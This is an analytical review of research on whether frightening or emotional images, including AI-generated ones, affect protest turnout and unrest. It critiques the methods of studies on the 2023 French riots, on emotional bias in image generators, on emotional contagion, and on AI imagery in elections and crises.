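The timing is the best reason to believe the result. Events in linked towns predicted events in a town one day later, but not on the same day or two or three days later. Events elsewhere didn't predict a town's events the day before, either. If similar problems alone explained why linked towns rioted together, their events on the same day should have been correlated too.

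The fixed effects remove less than they seem to. France has almost 35,000 municipalities, about 94% of them with fewer than 5,000 people, so the day effect mostly reflects places where nothing happened. *Les émeutes urbaines de l'été 2023* (2026), a study by CESDIP, a French research centre on crime and justice, reports that the towns that had riots were more often urban, and often poor. If unrest rose and fell in the cities while villages stayed quiet, subtracting a national average would leave most of that wave in the data. Cities probably also have the most Instagram links, so exposure could pick up some of the wave. Adding a separate straight-line trend for each town hardly changed the estimate, but a straight line can't fit a wave that rises for two days and then collapses.

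The attempt to separate online ties from other ties is also weak. Subtracting the expected comments barely changed the measure, as the standard deviation of the links between towns fell only from 0.1977 to 0.1972. The researchers got similar results with the unadjusted links and concluded that Instagram links are largely independent of other connections. But distance and population are poor measures of who knows whom. Cousins in Marseille and Roubaix who comment on each other's photos probably also phone each other and share videos elsewhere. President Macron blamed TikTok and Snapchat by name, according to Euronews' *France riots* (2023), an Associated Press article, and the study has no data from either platform. The study is therefore better evidence that the unrest followed young people's social ties than that Instagram spread it.

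Protests can also affect what happens online. *The Lifecycle of Protests in the Digital Age* (Boyer, Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) describes a movement in which online organising first helped to produce large, peaceful protests. Those protests then set off a second wave of more radical online activity, and about half of the later radicalisation came from moderates leaving. Someone who looked only at the second wave might wrongly conclude that radical posts had created the movement.

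### What kinds of posts went with more or less unrest

To study content, Casanueva-Artís and colleagues collected the 1,150 most-liked posts with the hashtags #Nahel or #Nael. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to classify each post by its attitude to the protests, the emotions it was likely to trigger, and whether it showed violence or called for action. They then measured each town's exposure to each kind of post through the same network of earlier comments.

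Exposure to posts supporting the movement was associated with more events, and exposure to posts supporting the police with fewer. The table covers 534 supportive posts. Each effect is the change in events per million towns per day for one extra unit of exposure, compared with an average of about 2,200. The rows overlap and come from several models, so their effects can't be added together.

| Kind of supportive post | Posts | Comments on posts about Merzouk | Protests and riots |
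|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly frightening | 15 | +400 (not significant) | −159 |
| Strongly angering | 331 | +18 | +3 (not significant) |
| Strongly saddening | 330 | +19 | +8 |
| Police presence or repression | 309 | +24 | −9 |
| Clashes with police | 66 | +30 (not significant) | −31 |
| Violence | 104 | +17 | −14 |
| General call to action | 204 | +24 | +11 |
| Specific time, place or advice | 54 | +27 (not significant) | +31 |

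This at first seems the strongest evidence against the warning about image generators, because the outcome measured is real protests and fear is associated with fewer of them.

#### Fifteen frightening posts

The fear result is based on very few posts. The draft's text gives the share of frightening posts as 28%, but its table of descriptive statistics gives 2.8%, which is 15 of the 534. Fifteen posts are too few to represent frightening images in general. If three or four of them came from one city on the night its riots ended, they could account for much of the estimate.

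The reported uncertainty is also much too small. The standard error is about 11 on an estimate of −159, which would make this one of the most precise results in the paper. It is clustered by town, which treats towns as independent evidence even though all of them were exposed to the same 15 posts. A coincidence involving one post would affect every town linked to the place it came from.

Police numbers could explain the result even if fear had no effect. The riots faded after France deployed an unprecedented number of police. More officers on the streets make frightening pictures more likely and riots harder to start. If the deployment was heaviest in certain cities, the town and day effects would not remove its influence on the result.

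Timing makes this harder to rule out. For the baseline result, the researchers used events from the day before, because the riots happened at night and people elsewhere needed time to react. For the content results, they used posts from the same day, which could include pictures of police charges posted after a riot, too late to keep anyone away from it.

The emotion labels also have problems. GPT-4o mini rated the picture, any text in it and the caption together, so a frightening caption could make an ordinary photograph count as a frightening post. The researchers rightly asked the model which emotions a viewer would feel, but its answer is a guess, and the relevant viewers were mostly teenagers, who may have found a line of riot police more infuriating than frightening. The researchers checked a sample of the event classifications by hand but do not report a similar check for the emotions.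 Only a rating of "high" counted as fear, so the comparison group included moderately frightening posts.

#### Pictures of repression

The results for repression draw on more posts, 309 in all. Exposure to these posts was associated with more comments and fewer events, and the researchers emphasise that such posts attract attention but discourage action. Pictures and descriptions of clashes accounted for most of the fall in events. With those separated out, other posts about repression had no significant effect on events.

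Posts featuring repression were associated with more comments than no post at all (+24), but supportive posts without repression were associated with even more (+30), so repression apparently drew no more attention than other supportive posts did.

These results also shouldn't be read as evidence about fear, because at most 15 of the 309 posts about repression can have received a high fear rating from the model. Posts about clashes may have put people off protesting by telling them that the police were out in force. A calm message with the same information might have deterred them just as well.

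The study's claim about pictures is also weaker than it looks. Supportive posts with an image as the main focus had a significant effect on events (+7.6). The effect of supportive posts without such an image (+5.3) was not significant, but its standard error was 4.6, so the two effects could easily be equal. Posts without a prominent image were also associated with more comments.

#### Practical information

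In the content tests, posts giving a time, a place or practical advice had the largest positive effect on events. The coordination model would predict this, since people are more willing to go out when they know where others will be. The French Senate's report *Émeutes de juin 2023* (2024) describes similar uses of social media during the riots. Groups used location sharing to assemble, and group chats to obtain firework mortars and follow police movements.

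However, a post about a planned event may reflect organisation that would have brought people out anyway. If activists in five towns agree by phone to march on Thursday, each group will post the details and each town will have a march. The posts may add people to those marches, but the study can't show how many because it counts events.

### How frightening pictures could spread and still keep people at home

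Casas and Webb Williams found that pictures evoking fear got more retweets. This seems to conflict with the French result, but both findings can hold if fear affects sharing a picture and joining a march differently. The dangers that keep a frightened person away from a march don't apply to sharing a picture, and frightened people may even share one to warn their friends.

A frightening picture could increase online sharing while reducing turnout. Suppose one reaches 1,000 supporters of a march, 100 of whom had planned to go. Twenty people share it, when only ten would have shared a dull picture, and fifteen of the 100 decide to stay at home. Sharing has doubled and turnout has fallen by 15%, but a researcher who had only the retweets would report that the picture mobilised people.

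The French study doesn't quite show that the same frightening posts raised engagement and lowered the number of protest events. According to the abstract, fear-inducing or repressive imagery discourages protest "despite increasing attention", but the increase in comments is statistically significant only for repressive imagery. Comments also differ from retweets, since people often comment to argue. Some of the retweets in the American study may also have come from opponents of the protest.

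### Emotions on protesters' faces and in their tweets

*Taken at Face Value* (2025) compared emotions with protest size, which the French study did not measure. The researchers used computer vision software to analyse 37,558 faces in 7,824 protest images with known locations, taken from twelve waves of protest in ten countries.

The software detected anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise throughout the protests, with happiness peaking on the first day. The direction of the link between an emotion and protest size was sometimes unexpected. The same emotion could be associated with larger protests in one country and smaller protests in another, so an average across the ten countries would be a poor guide to any of them.

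The study measured emotion on the faces in the pictures, so it can't show what viewers felt. The people pictured had also already joined the protest, and anyone too frightened to attend is missing. Frightened faces in a large crowd therefore wouldn't show that fear brought people there.

*Taken at Face Value* also found that models using only same-day emotions did better than models that included emotions from earlier days. This suggests, as the paper concludes, that emotions and protests change together more than emotions cause protests to change. A large turnout can make people happy, and a police charge can frighten the crowd and shrink it within the same hour.

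De Choudhury and colleagues found that emotions expressed in tweets preceded changes in protest turnout, although they studied words rather than pictures. They collected about 29 million tweets from four periods of Black Lives Matter protest in 2014 and 2015 and scored them with a dictionary of emotional words. They compared each day's scores with the number of people who protested across the United States the next day. Protests tended to be larger after days with more sadness and smaller after days with more anger or more anxiety.

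The result for anxiety fits the idea that fear keeps people at home. The result for anger is harder to reconcile with the experiments in which anger made people more willing to act. De Choudhury and colleagues suggest that empowerment may replace anger and anxiety as people come together, and they found that greater use of words like "we" was also associated with larger protests. Timing could also explain the result for anger, since people may be angriest on the day of a killing or a court decision, while the largest marches take a few days to organise and may draw people who are by then mostly grieving.

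The dictionary counts angry, anxious and sad words as kinds of negative emotion, and the model also included negative emotion as a whole, which had a strong positive link with turnout. The coefficient for anger therefore compares days with equally negative tweets, and doesn't show that an angrier day overall led to a smaller protest.

The individual coefficients are unreliable because the four periods cover only about 109 days and the model has around 35 variables, many of them closely related. The paper's text links more frequent words about death to larger protests, but its table gives a negative coefficient.

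Online activity can be a misleading measure of turnout. In the first period, after the police killing of Michael Brown in Ferguson, the researchers collected 13.3 million tweets and counted 30,371 protesters. In the third, centred on New York, they collected fewer than 900,000 tweets and counted 63,744 protesters. They used different hashtags in the two periods, so the tweet counts aren't strictly comparable, but they clearly didn't show which period had more people on the streets.

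De Choudhury and colleagues say they can't make causal claims and didn't check whether the people tweeting were the people protesting. Their model predicted turnout to within 20% on 81% of days, compared with 48% for a prediction based only on the previous day's turnout. Police could use such a forecast to plan even if nothing in the tweets persuaded anyone to march.

### From protest to instability

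None of this evidence about emotions separates protest from political instability. The French study comes closest because many of its events were riots, but the researchers also counted peaceful gatherings. A march like the one on 29 June, when several thousand people marched through Nanterre in Merzouk's memory, counts as one event, the same as a night of arson.

CESDIP warns that averages of the unrest combine clashes with the police, street protest, damage to buildings and looting, which may have different causes. In police records, the destruction of private property began to fall on 30 June, while thefts fell only on 1 July, when violence peaked. The Sénat describes an early phase directed at the police and public buildings, followed by a wave of destruction and looting from 30 June or 1 July.

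Pictures could affect protest and looting differently. A photograph of police charging a crowd might deter someone who wanted to protest at the town hall, while a looter might learn from it that the police are busy there. A combined count of protests and looting would conceal both effects.

Some rioters had motives other than the killing, which further weakens the connection. In a sample that government inspectors analysed, only 8% explained their participation by Merzouk's death and 10% by opposition to the police, according to the Sénat. These percentages may be too low for rioters in general because, as CESDIP points out, the people who reached the courts were a small fraction of those involved and differed from the rest. But if even some of the rioters came to loot, posts about police violence can't account for all of the unrest.

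The events list also misses many places. The Sénat reports some violence in 672 municipalities, more than twice the 305 in the Instagram study, though over a slightly longer period. The study could therefore count a town with a few burned cars and no press coverage as quiet. If journalists were more likely to report riots in towns that were prominent online, the missing events could make Instagram look more important than it was.

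#### Why a warning sign is not a cause

Posts about the 2023 riots increased slightly before the riots did, which the French Senate presents as proof that social media influenced the violence. But we should expect that order even if the posts had no effect, because people can react online to a video of a killing within minutes, while a riot over it can't start until enough people have gathered, often after dark.

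Research on the war in Ukraine raises the same problem on a larger scale. *Visual narratives and political instability*, the published version of the Telegram study by Theisen, Yankoski and colleagues, examined posts by 989 Russian military bloggers before and after the invasion of 24 February 2022. It reports that their posts rose by 8,925% and their images by 5,352% in the two weeks before the invasion.

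Those percentages exaggerate the warning. According to the earlier version, *An Avalanche of Images on Telegram Preceded Russia's Full-Scale Invasion of Ukraine*, they compare 15 February with the start of the invasion on the 24th, so the higher figure may include people's reactions to the invasion itself. In the month from mid-February, the accounts posted 144,048 images, still about four times as many as in the same month of 2021. The researchers also detected faster posting from 4 February, nearly three weeks before the invasion.

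But Russia had been massing troops near the border for months, and bloggers who write about a war will post more as it approaches, so the increase in posts doesn't show that the pictures helped cause the war. The researchers write that "social media posts do not cause instability", although they think posts can influence it by strengthening loyalty within a group, presenting opponents as a threat and making people unsure what is true. They didn't test whether the images had any of these effects on viewers.

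One war is also too few to show how reliable the warning sign is. Suppose, for illustration, that similar surges happened before 20 international crises and only two led to war. A surge would then mean a 10% chance of war, which might be worth knowing but is far from a reliable forecast. To estimate the real figure, researchers would have to include the surges that weren't followed by war.

Experts examined 362 randomly chosen groups of similar images and judged only 33 groups, about 9%, politically important. Their examples include a stamp mocking a Russian warship and a false story that the actor Leonardo DiCaprio had given Ukraine $10 million. The researchers did not measure how many of the images frightened anyone.

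## Whether image generators make images more fearful than requested

The warning about image generators also depends on how many frightening pictures they produce. If they make no more than people would otherwise have used, the effect of such pictures on turnout hardly matters. The evidence that they make more comes mainly from Mehta and Buntain, who first posted their paper in November 2024 as *Emotional Images* and have since revised and renamed it.

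### Reading emotions in prompts and pictures

Mehta and Buntain took 10,000 pairs of prompts and images from DiffusionDB, a public collection of images people made in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion. They used software to assign an emotion to each prompt and each image, then compared the emotions.

They tried three ways of reading the pictures. One was to train a classifier on pictures that people had labelled with emotions. Another was to ask a model that handles both images and text, without training it for the task. The last was to have a program write a caption and look for the emotion in that. The trained classifier did best, with an F1 score of about 0.73. F1 combines precision, the share of pictures labelled "fear" that deserve the label, with recall, the share of fearful pictures that get it:

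F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the classifier's recall and precision for fear were both 73%, it would miss 27 of every 100 fearful pictures, and 27 of every 100 pictures it labelled fearful would not be fearful.

For the prompts, Mehta and Buntain mapped the categories of GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled by emotion, onto six emotions. Reddit comments often express feelings, but prompts are more often lists of things to draw, so they gave the software much less evidence of emotion.

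### What the two rates for fear mean

Mehta and Buntain report two rates for each emotion. For fear, they are:

true-positive rate = fearful images from fearful prompts / all fearful prompts

false-positive rate = fearful images from other prompts / all other prompts

Fearful prompts led to fearful images about 60% of the time, and other prompts did so almost 40% of the time. Both rates were higher for fear than for any other emotion.

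The second rate affects far more images, because most prompts aren't fearful. Suppose 100 prompts out of 1,000 are, and round the second rate up to 40%:

| | Fearful image | Other image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful prompt | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Other prompt | 360 | 540 | 900 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

Of the 420 fearful images, 360 came from prompts that weren't fearful. That is 86%.

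At one point, Mehta and Buntain mistakenly treat the 40% false-positive rate as a share of the fearful images. It is a share of the prompts without fear (360 of 900), while the share of fearful images that nobody asked for is 360 of 420. Both shares would be 40% if half of all prompts were fearful, since 500 fearful prompts would give 300 fearful images and the other 500 would give 200. But the prompts in their data mainly expressed excitement, so the mistake makes their result sound weaker than it is, provided that the labels are right.

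### Whether the labels are right

Mehta and Buntain found almost no correlation between the emotions in the prompts and those in the images, which is a good reason to doubt the labels. The highest correlation for any emotion was about 0.06.

A correlation can be low partly because an emotion is rare. In the example with 100 fearful prompts, the correlation for fear would be about 0.12, twice the highest that Mehta and Buntain report (0.06). If they calculated their correlations from the same yes-or-no labels as the rates, a correlation of 0.06 would mean that only about 2% of the prompts were fearful and that about 97% of the fearful images came from prompts that were not.

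That figure could mean that Stable Diffusion makes frightening pictures whatever the mood of the prompt. But several features of the method make it likely that the software misclassified the prompts, the pictures or both.

First, the categories don't include "neutral". A picture of a bowl of fruit on a table has to be labelled amusing, frightening or something else on the list, and so does the prompt that asked for it. Anything neutral gets the label of the emotion it most resembles, which for a dimly lit picture could easily be fear.

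The classifier also assigns each picture only one emotion. A picture of a storm over a mountain may leave most people awed and slightly afraid. If the classifier scores fear slightly higher than any other emotion, the picture counts as fearful, just as a picture of a man with a knife does.

The most serious problem is that a prompt can ask for a frightening scene without using an emotional word. Someone who types "abandoned hospital, midnight, fog" wants a creepy picture. If the software finds no fear in those words and the picture is creepy, the pair counts as a false positive, even though the generator produced what the user wanted. The invented prompt "police at an evening protest", which produced batons and smoke it didn't mention, would also count as a false positive. Only the police picture is evidence of a bias towards fear, but the false-positive rate doesn't distinguish between the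 two pictures.

Finally, the classifier makes mistakes even on ordinary photographs, and many images in DiffusionDB are fantasy art. Mehta and Buntain also tested it on Flickr photographs and random noise. These tests can reveal a classifier that labels every kind of image as fearful, but a classifier could pass both and still mislabel moody digital paintings of castles, which don't look much like photographs or noise.

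A modest error of this kind could account for much of the result. Suppose that 15% of the images from prompts without fear frighten people, and that the classifier correctly labels 80% of those. If it also labels 30% of the harmless images as fearful, the false-positive rate would be 0.15 × 80% + 0.85 × 30%, or 37.5%. That is close to the published figure, even though the generator's real rate in this example is only 15%.

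### Newer generators

Stable Diffusion's 2022 output is a poor guide to what the image generators people use now produce. In the revised paper, Mehta and Buntain added tests, with 1,642 prompts, of OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion. They also name Google's Gemini in the abstract but report no results for it.

The extra tests can show whether the pattern depends on one generator, but not whether the emotion labels are accurate. If the software misses fear in prompts or over-detects it in pictures, switching generators won't correct the error. An emotion found in 2% of the 1,642 prompts would appear in only about 33, too few to estimate a true-positive rate precisely.

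#### People's ratings of eight generators

A better check is to ask people what they feel. In *EmoGenie*, Xing, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 prompts for scenes meant to evoke one of eight emotions, 50 for each, and ran them through eight generators. They wrote another 400 prompts for pictures of a person showing a particular emotion. Fifteen people labelled each picture, and a picture counted as a success if the intended emotion got the most votes or tied for the most.

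| Generator | Fear prompts that evoked fear | Contentment prompts that evoked contentment | Prompts for a frightened person that produced one |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-Σ (2024) | 70% | 90% | 12% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) | 56% | 88% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 70% | 94% | 23% |
| FLUX.2 (2025) | 74% | 96% | 43% |
| Z-Image (2025) | 70% | 98% | 42% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 90% | 98% | 47% |
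| Seedream 5.0 (2026) | 92% | 94% | 20% |
| GPT-Image-2 (2026) | 90% | 100% | 87% |

These generators respond to the mood of a prompt. When the weaker ones failed on a fear prompt, their pictures tended to evoke awe or contentment instead, so the pictures were less frightening than requested.

The results also give a rough upper limit on how often the generators evoke fear when it wasn't requested. GPT-Image-2 missed the intended emotion on 94 of the 350 prompts meant to evoke something other than fear. Even if all 94 images had frightened people, its false-positive rate for fear would be 27%, leaving aside tied votes. The real rate must be much lower, because 63 of the failures were on prompts for anger or amusement, and across the generators people often saw disgust in the images meant to evoke anger and contentment in those meant to evoke amusement. Stable Diffusion 3 had the most failures,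 and its rate would reach about 41% only if all of them had frightened people.

Xing and colleagues wrote their prompts to evoke particular emotions, so the results don't show what happens when someone asks for an ordinary scene, such as a bus stop or a town hall. Their raters had no neutral option for scenes and agreed only moderately about what the scenes made them feel. One fear prompt, "a long dark corridor with no visible end", contains no emotional word. Software that detects emotion from a prompt's wording could easily miss the fear, and would then count every picture that correctly conveyed fear as a false positive.

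#### Generators that avoid fear

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe their result as the opposite of Mehta and Buntain's. They studied the effects of tuning a generator to make pictures that people like. Developers often do this with a reward model, a program trained to predict which of two pictures people would prefer. The reward model scores the generator's pictures, and training pushes the generator towards higher scores.

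The researchers wrote 30 prompts with a blank for the emotion and filled it with "happy", "sad", "angry" or "fearful" wording. They used a program to score how well each generated face matched the requested emotion. DanceFlux, a version of the Flux generator heavily tuned for attractive pictures, averaged 0.61 for happy faces but only 0.33 for fearful ones. Flux Dev, the version it was built from, averaged 0.50 for both. DanceFlux often produced neutral or even cheerful faces when given prompts for negative emotions.

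Some reward models seem to directly cause generators to make images less fearful than requested. Guo and colleagues edited pictures of happy people to make them look afraid, changing as little else as possible. When the prompt asked for fear, a reward model called HPSv3 scored the fearful version higher only 32% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. An ordinary program for matching pictures to text, which was not trained on what people like, scored the fearful version higher 79% of the time.

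This doesn't directly contradict Mehta and Buntain, because they measured fear that appeared without a request, while Guo and colleagues measured failures to produce it on request. Guo and colleagues also measured the emotion the images depicted, not the emotion they evoked. DanceFlux is an extreme case as well. Google's Nano Banana, a commercial product, scored 0.80 for fearful faces and 0.60 for happy ones.

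The study does show that common training methods can push a generator away from fear. Any bias therefore depends on how developers tuned the model, so a finding about Stable Diffusion in 2022 may not hold for its successors.

#### Gloom that depends on the subject

Image generators give some subjects a negative tone even when the prompt doesn't request one. In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), SDXL and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 produced images with mostly negative moods for prompts about mental disorders. A generator could produce cheerful images on average and still make protests look menacing, so a study of protest prompts would be more useful here than another average across all kinds of prompts.

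In the same study, software rated SDXL's pictures as more negative than DALL-E 3's, but human evaluators chose DALL-E 3's as the more negative in 66 of 93 judgements. This disagreement is another reason to be careful about relying on software alone to judge whether image generators produce negative pictures.

### Compared with the pictures people would otherwise use

The warning holds only if generated pictures are more frightening than the ones they replace, and comparing a picture with its prompt can't show that. If a news site used a mildly unsettling AI-generated image instead of a terrifying photograph, its page would be less frightening, however calm the prompt was.

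*The Affective Nature of AI-Generated News Images* (Paik, Bonna and colleagues, 2023) compared the pictures published with 200 American news stories about gun violence and climate change with pictures that DALL-E 2, an older OpenAI generator, made from the headlines. People were asked how they felt about each picture. The 12 possible answers included four that the researchers classed as neutral: curiosity, confusion, realisation and surprise.

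Before reading the headline, people reacted neutrally to 141 of the 200 AI-generated images, mostly with curiosity or confusion. Fear was among the most common reactions to the published pictures. Adding the headline changed reactions to 88 of the 141 neutral images, half to positive emotions and half to negative ones.

The study does not establish that generators make news images less frightening. It had only seven raters, who each handled about 29 stories and knew which pictures were AI-generated. DALL-E 2 also rejected some headlines as too violent or political, and Paik and colleagues replaced them with others, so the stories most likely to produce frightening pictures may be missing. Many of the images were poor, which probably explains some of the confusion. Even so, the study shows that results can change a lot when people are allowed to say that a picture has no clear emotional effect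 on them.

Better generators can produce images that frighten people when a user intends it. For *Using Artificial Intelligence to Generate Affective Images*, Behnke, Kłoskowski and colleagues (2026) made 847 pictures covering 12 emotions for psychology experiments and refined them with local experts in different cultures. Across six studies with 2,470 participants from 58 countries, the pictures evoked emotions about as effectively as those in existing research collections.

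The AI-generated pictures evoked negative emotions such as sadness and anger slightly less strongly, according to PsyPost's *AI can generate images that are just as effective at triggering human emotions as traditional photographs*. The researchers noted that the generators' safety filters often blocked even mildly upsetting content. Like the tuning that Guo and colleagues studied, those filters tend to make images less frightening. They would not restrict someone who uses a downloaded generator without them.

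### The proposed feedback loop

Mehta and Buntain are more worried that a small bias could grow through the cycle Buntain described, in which emotional images attract engagement, enter the training data and lead generators to make more of them. This is a hypothesis that they did not test.

Some evidence supports the first link. Fearful pictures got more retweets in the Twitter study they cite, although pictures evoking enthusiasm did too. PsyPost's *Cognitive biases and emotional triggers make AI generated images highly deceptive* reports that AI-generated images on Facebook about nostalgia, older people and neglect often drew strong reactions. A loop driven by engagement might therefore produce more images of lonely older people rather than of riot police.

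The later links are harder to establish. A picture with 10,000 shares doesn't necessarily appear 10,000 times in the training data, because developers often remove duplicates and filter the data. To show that the loop exists, researchers would need evidence that popular fearful images are still over-represented after these steps, and that a generator trained on them makes more fearful pictures from the same prompts.

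#### Emotional contagion on Facebook

The loop would be stronger if seeing gloomy posts also led people to write gloomier ones. The best-known test of this is Kramer, Guillory and Hancock's *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). For one week in January 2012, the researchers changed what 689,003 Facebook users saw. Some users saw fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. In the control groups, Facebook left out a similar number of posts at random.

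When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in what they wrote fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. When they saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. Someone who wrote 1,000 words that week would have changed about one of them. The effect sizes (*d*) were between 0.001 and 0.02, so even the largest was a tenth of the invented example of 0.2 near the start of this report.

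The experiment shows that emotional posts can slightly change what other people write. It doesn't show that frightening pictures make people afraid, because Kramer and colleagues removed posts instead of adding any, classified them by their words and didn't measure fear. They also found no sign that negative posts had a stronger effect than positive ones, and the loop would make the internet steadily gloomier only if negative posts had the stronger effect.

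The users had not given specific consent or had a chance to opt out. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, defended the decision to publish but wrote that Facebook's data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out.

*Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014), which also studied text, found a similar pattern without changing what anyone saw. Rain in one city affected the emotional content of status messages written by people there and by their friends in cities where it wasn't raining. The rain could not have affected those friends directly, so the effect most likely spread through the messages.

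#### Which way the loop would run

A simple model shows what would decide whether the bias grows. Let the odds of fear be the number of fearful images in the training data divided by the number of others, and suppose that each new generator copies the mix it was trained on. Then:

new odds = old odds × *w* × *k*

Here *w* is how much more often a fearful image gets reposted and collected than another image, and *k* is how much of that advantage remains after developers filter and tune. If 10% of images are fearful, *w* is 1.5 and developers don't filter or tune (*k* = 1), the share rises to 14% after one generation of models, 20% after two and 27% after three. If filtering and tuning cut *k* to 0.6, then *w* × *k* is 0.9, and the share falls to about 7.5% after three generations.

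The numbers are invented, and real training data also contains many old photographs, which would slow any change. But the loop does not necessarily grow just because people who share pictures prefer frightening ones. Developers who tune their models towards pleasant pictures, as DanceFlux's developers did, could cancel the effect of that preference even if they never considered protests.

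## AI-generated images in recent elections and unrest

People choose which generated pictures to post, so the images voters see can be more cheerful or more frightening than the generator's average output. For example, someone who generates four pictures of a candidate may post the most flattering one and delete the rest.

In *The Meme Is the Message*, Chang, Chen and colleagues studied 239,526 images posted on Instagram from 5 April to 9 August 2024, before the American presidential election. Meta then shut down the tool they were using to collect posts, so nearly three months of the campaign are missing.

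An OpenAI detection tool flagged about 5% of the images as AI-generated. GPT-4o mini identified about 10% of the posts as memes, which are mostly jokes that combine a picture with text. About 15% of the memes used AI-generated pictures. One showed Joe Biden's head on a cyborg, supposedly ready for the presidential debate.

AI-generated images got fewer likes and comments than other pictures about the election, while memes got more, by about 0.25 to 0.35 standard deviations. In simplified form, the model was:

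log(likes) = *a* + *b* × AI + *c* × meme + *g* × (AI × meme) + *d* × followers

Here *b* was negative, while *c* and *g* were positive. For a meme, replacing an ordinary picture with an AI-generated one changes the result by *b* + *g*. With invented values of −0.2 for *b* and 0.3 for *g*, the result rises by 0.1, but if *g* is only 0.1, it falls by 0.1. So a positive *g* doesn't prove that AI-generated memes do better than ordinary ones. Chang and colleagues describe the boost from combining AI with memes as slight, and the format clearly mattered more than whether AI had made the picture.

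Detection of AI-generated images may also be unreliable. Two assistants checked 500 random images and found that the automatic labels, for all topics and for AI generation, were right about 85 to 92% of the time. But if only 5% of images are AI-generated, a program that labelled every image genuine would be right 95% of the time. Labelling errors would usually make differences between AI-generated and other images look smaller than they are.

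The faces in AI-generated images looked slightly happier and more neutral than those in photographs, which looked about 5% angrier. This is the opposite of the gloom that Mehta and Buntain reported, but it describes the emotions on faces rather than those viewers feel. A smiling candidate can still frighten voters who dread that candidate's victory. The software that rated the faces was trained on real ones and may misread generated ones. The difference, if real, could arise because generators make happier faces or because people prefer to post them, and the study didn't separate these explanations.

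The study measured online engagement but not what the pictures made viewers feel. It is still evidence against the idea that a political picture spreads further simply because AI made it.

### Birds, deer and toads in Taiwan

The best evidence on AI-generated images in a protest movement comes from Taiwan. In May 2024, more than 100,000 people demonstrated in Taipei against reforms that expanded parliament's investigative powers, as part of what is known as the Bluebird movement. For *The First Mass Protest on Threads* (2026), Weener and Chang collected 62,321 posts and 21,572 images about the movement from Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter. The posts date from May 2024 to the start of June 2025.

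Many of the AI-generated images showed cute animals. The first demonstration took place on Qingdao East Road, and the Mandarin for "blue bird" (*qīngniǎo*) looks and sounds like "Qingdao". Activists adopted the bird to refer to the protest without naming it, because Meta had announced that it would show users less political content. The Mandarin for "winter deer" sounds like "East Road", and one popular picture crossed a deer with a blue bird. Another showed a whale curled around Taiwan.

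Opponents also depicted the Democratic Progressive Party, which supported the movement's later campaign to recall legislators, as toads and goblins. The toad partly referred to a post in which the party's legislators backed South Korea's declaration of martial law. Weener and Chang call such imagery "kawaii toxicity", from the Japanese word for cute, because the pictures make a hostile message look harmless.

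Photographs of people got the largest share of views, likes and reposts. Visuals that weren't photographs were reposted more than their views would suggest, and Weener and Chang conclude that people used AI-generated symbols to mobilise others. But the repost figures cover all non-photographic visuals, not just AI-generated ones, so they don't show how much the AI-generated birds and deer contributed. The category can include a plain poster giving the time and place of a rally, which people may repost because it is useful.

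Weener and Chang's data include views, which the data in the Twitter study of ShutdownA14 did not, so the researchers can calculate how often a view leads to a repost. Suppose a photograph gets 100 reposts from 10,000 views and a drawing gets 60 from 2,000. The photograph has more reposts, but 3% of the drawing's views led to a repost, compared with 1% of the photograph's.

The Taiwanese study doesn't compare the images with the size of the crowds. The blue bird took its name from a street where people were already protesting, so it can't explain why the first protesters came. It may have helped later by giving supporters a symbol they could recognise and share. If so, AI-generated images would have helped a protest without frightening anyone.

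### Changing the size of a crowd

Image generators can also make a protest look larger or smaller than it was. In *Seeing is Deceiving?*, Scholz and Weidmann (2025) took protest photographs from social media and used a generative model to add people to some and remove people from others. They then showed participants photographs from the set, including some from a protest in Chile on 25 October 2019, and asked them to estimate the size of the crowd.

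Compared with the unaltered pictures, participants gave higher estimates of crowd size when the model had enlarged the crowd and lower estimates when it had shrunk it. This comparison is cleaner than those in the experiments on frightening pictures, because the altered and unaltered versions show the same protest. However, the study measured estimates of crowd size, not willingness to act.

*Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements* sets out opposing theories about whether a bigger crowd attracts more people. In the coordination model, it does, because success looks more likely and each person is in less danger. But someone who sees a full square may decide that the protest can manage without her, which economists call free-riding. Or she may feel that she ought to do her share because so many others have.

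In *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders*, Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) ran two survey experiments around real climate demonstrations during a German national election. Learning how many people had protested made participants more confident that the movement could achieve something, but it didn't change their environmental attitudes or how they intended to vote.

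That confidence is one of the things people need before they join, so a fake picture of a crowd could plausibly raise turnout at the next protest. But it might not, since pictures of people marching together made students no more willing to act than neutral pictures did in Baş and Grabe's experiment.

Broad Street Review's *A fake photo of Philly's No Kings 3 march went viral* reports that a false picture of an enormous crowd in Philadelphia spread after the No Kings protests of 28 March 2026. The real turnout was already large, with at least 8 million people at more than 3,000 protests that day, by early counts. The picture could not have drawn people to a march that had already happened, and the article offers no evidence about later turnout. It also describes such pictures as exciting, which is different from frightening.

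Scholz and Weidmann point out that political actors also have reasons to make crowds look smaller, particularly in autocracies, where protest is one of the few ways to show discontent. A ruler who wanted people to stay at home could circulate pictures of a half-empty square instead of police violence. The half-empty square might discourage people without making them angry.

### Fear during the California wildfires

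Wildfires that began in January 2025 destroyed more than 18,000 buildings in Southern California. *Communicating the Crisis or Misinforming the Public?* (Elhosary, Issaka and colleagues, 2026) examined AI-generated images and videos of the fires, including one of the Hollywood sign in flames. According to the abstract, such visuals intensified public fear and complicated emergency responses. The study did not measure fear separately, so it does not test the third step in the argument about protest, that viewers become afraid.

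The researchers took 83 posts on X whose pictures or videos fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and classified the first 100 comments on each. They counted a comment as negative if it expressed "fear or skepticism", so "I'm terrified for my sister in Pasadena" and "this is obviously fake" would both count as negative. About 39% of the 8,300 comments were negative, 35% were positive and 26% were neutral.

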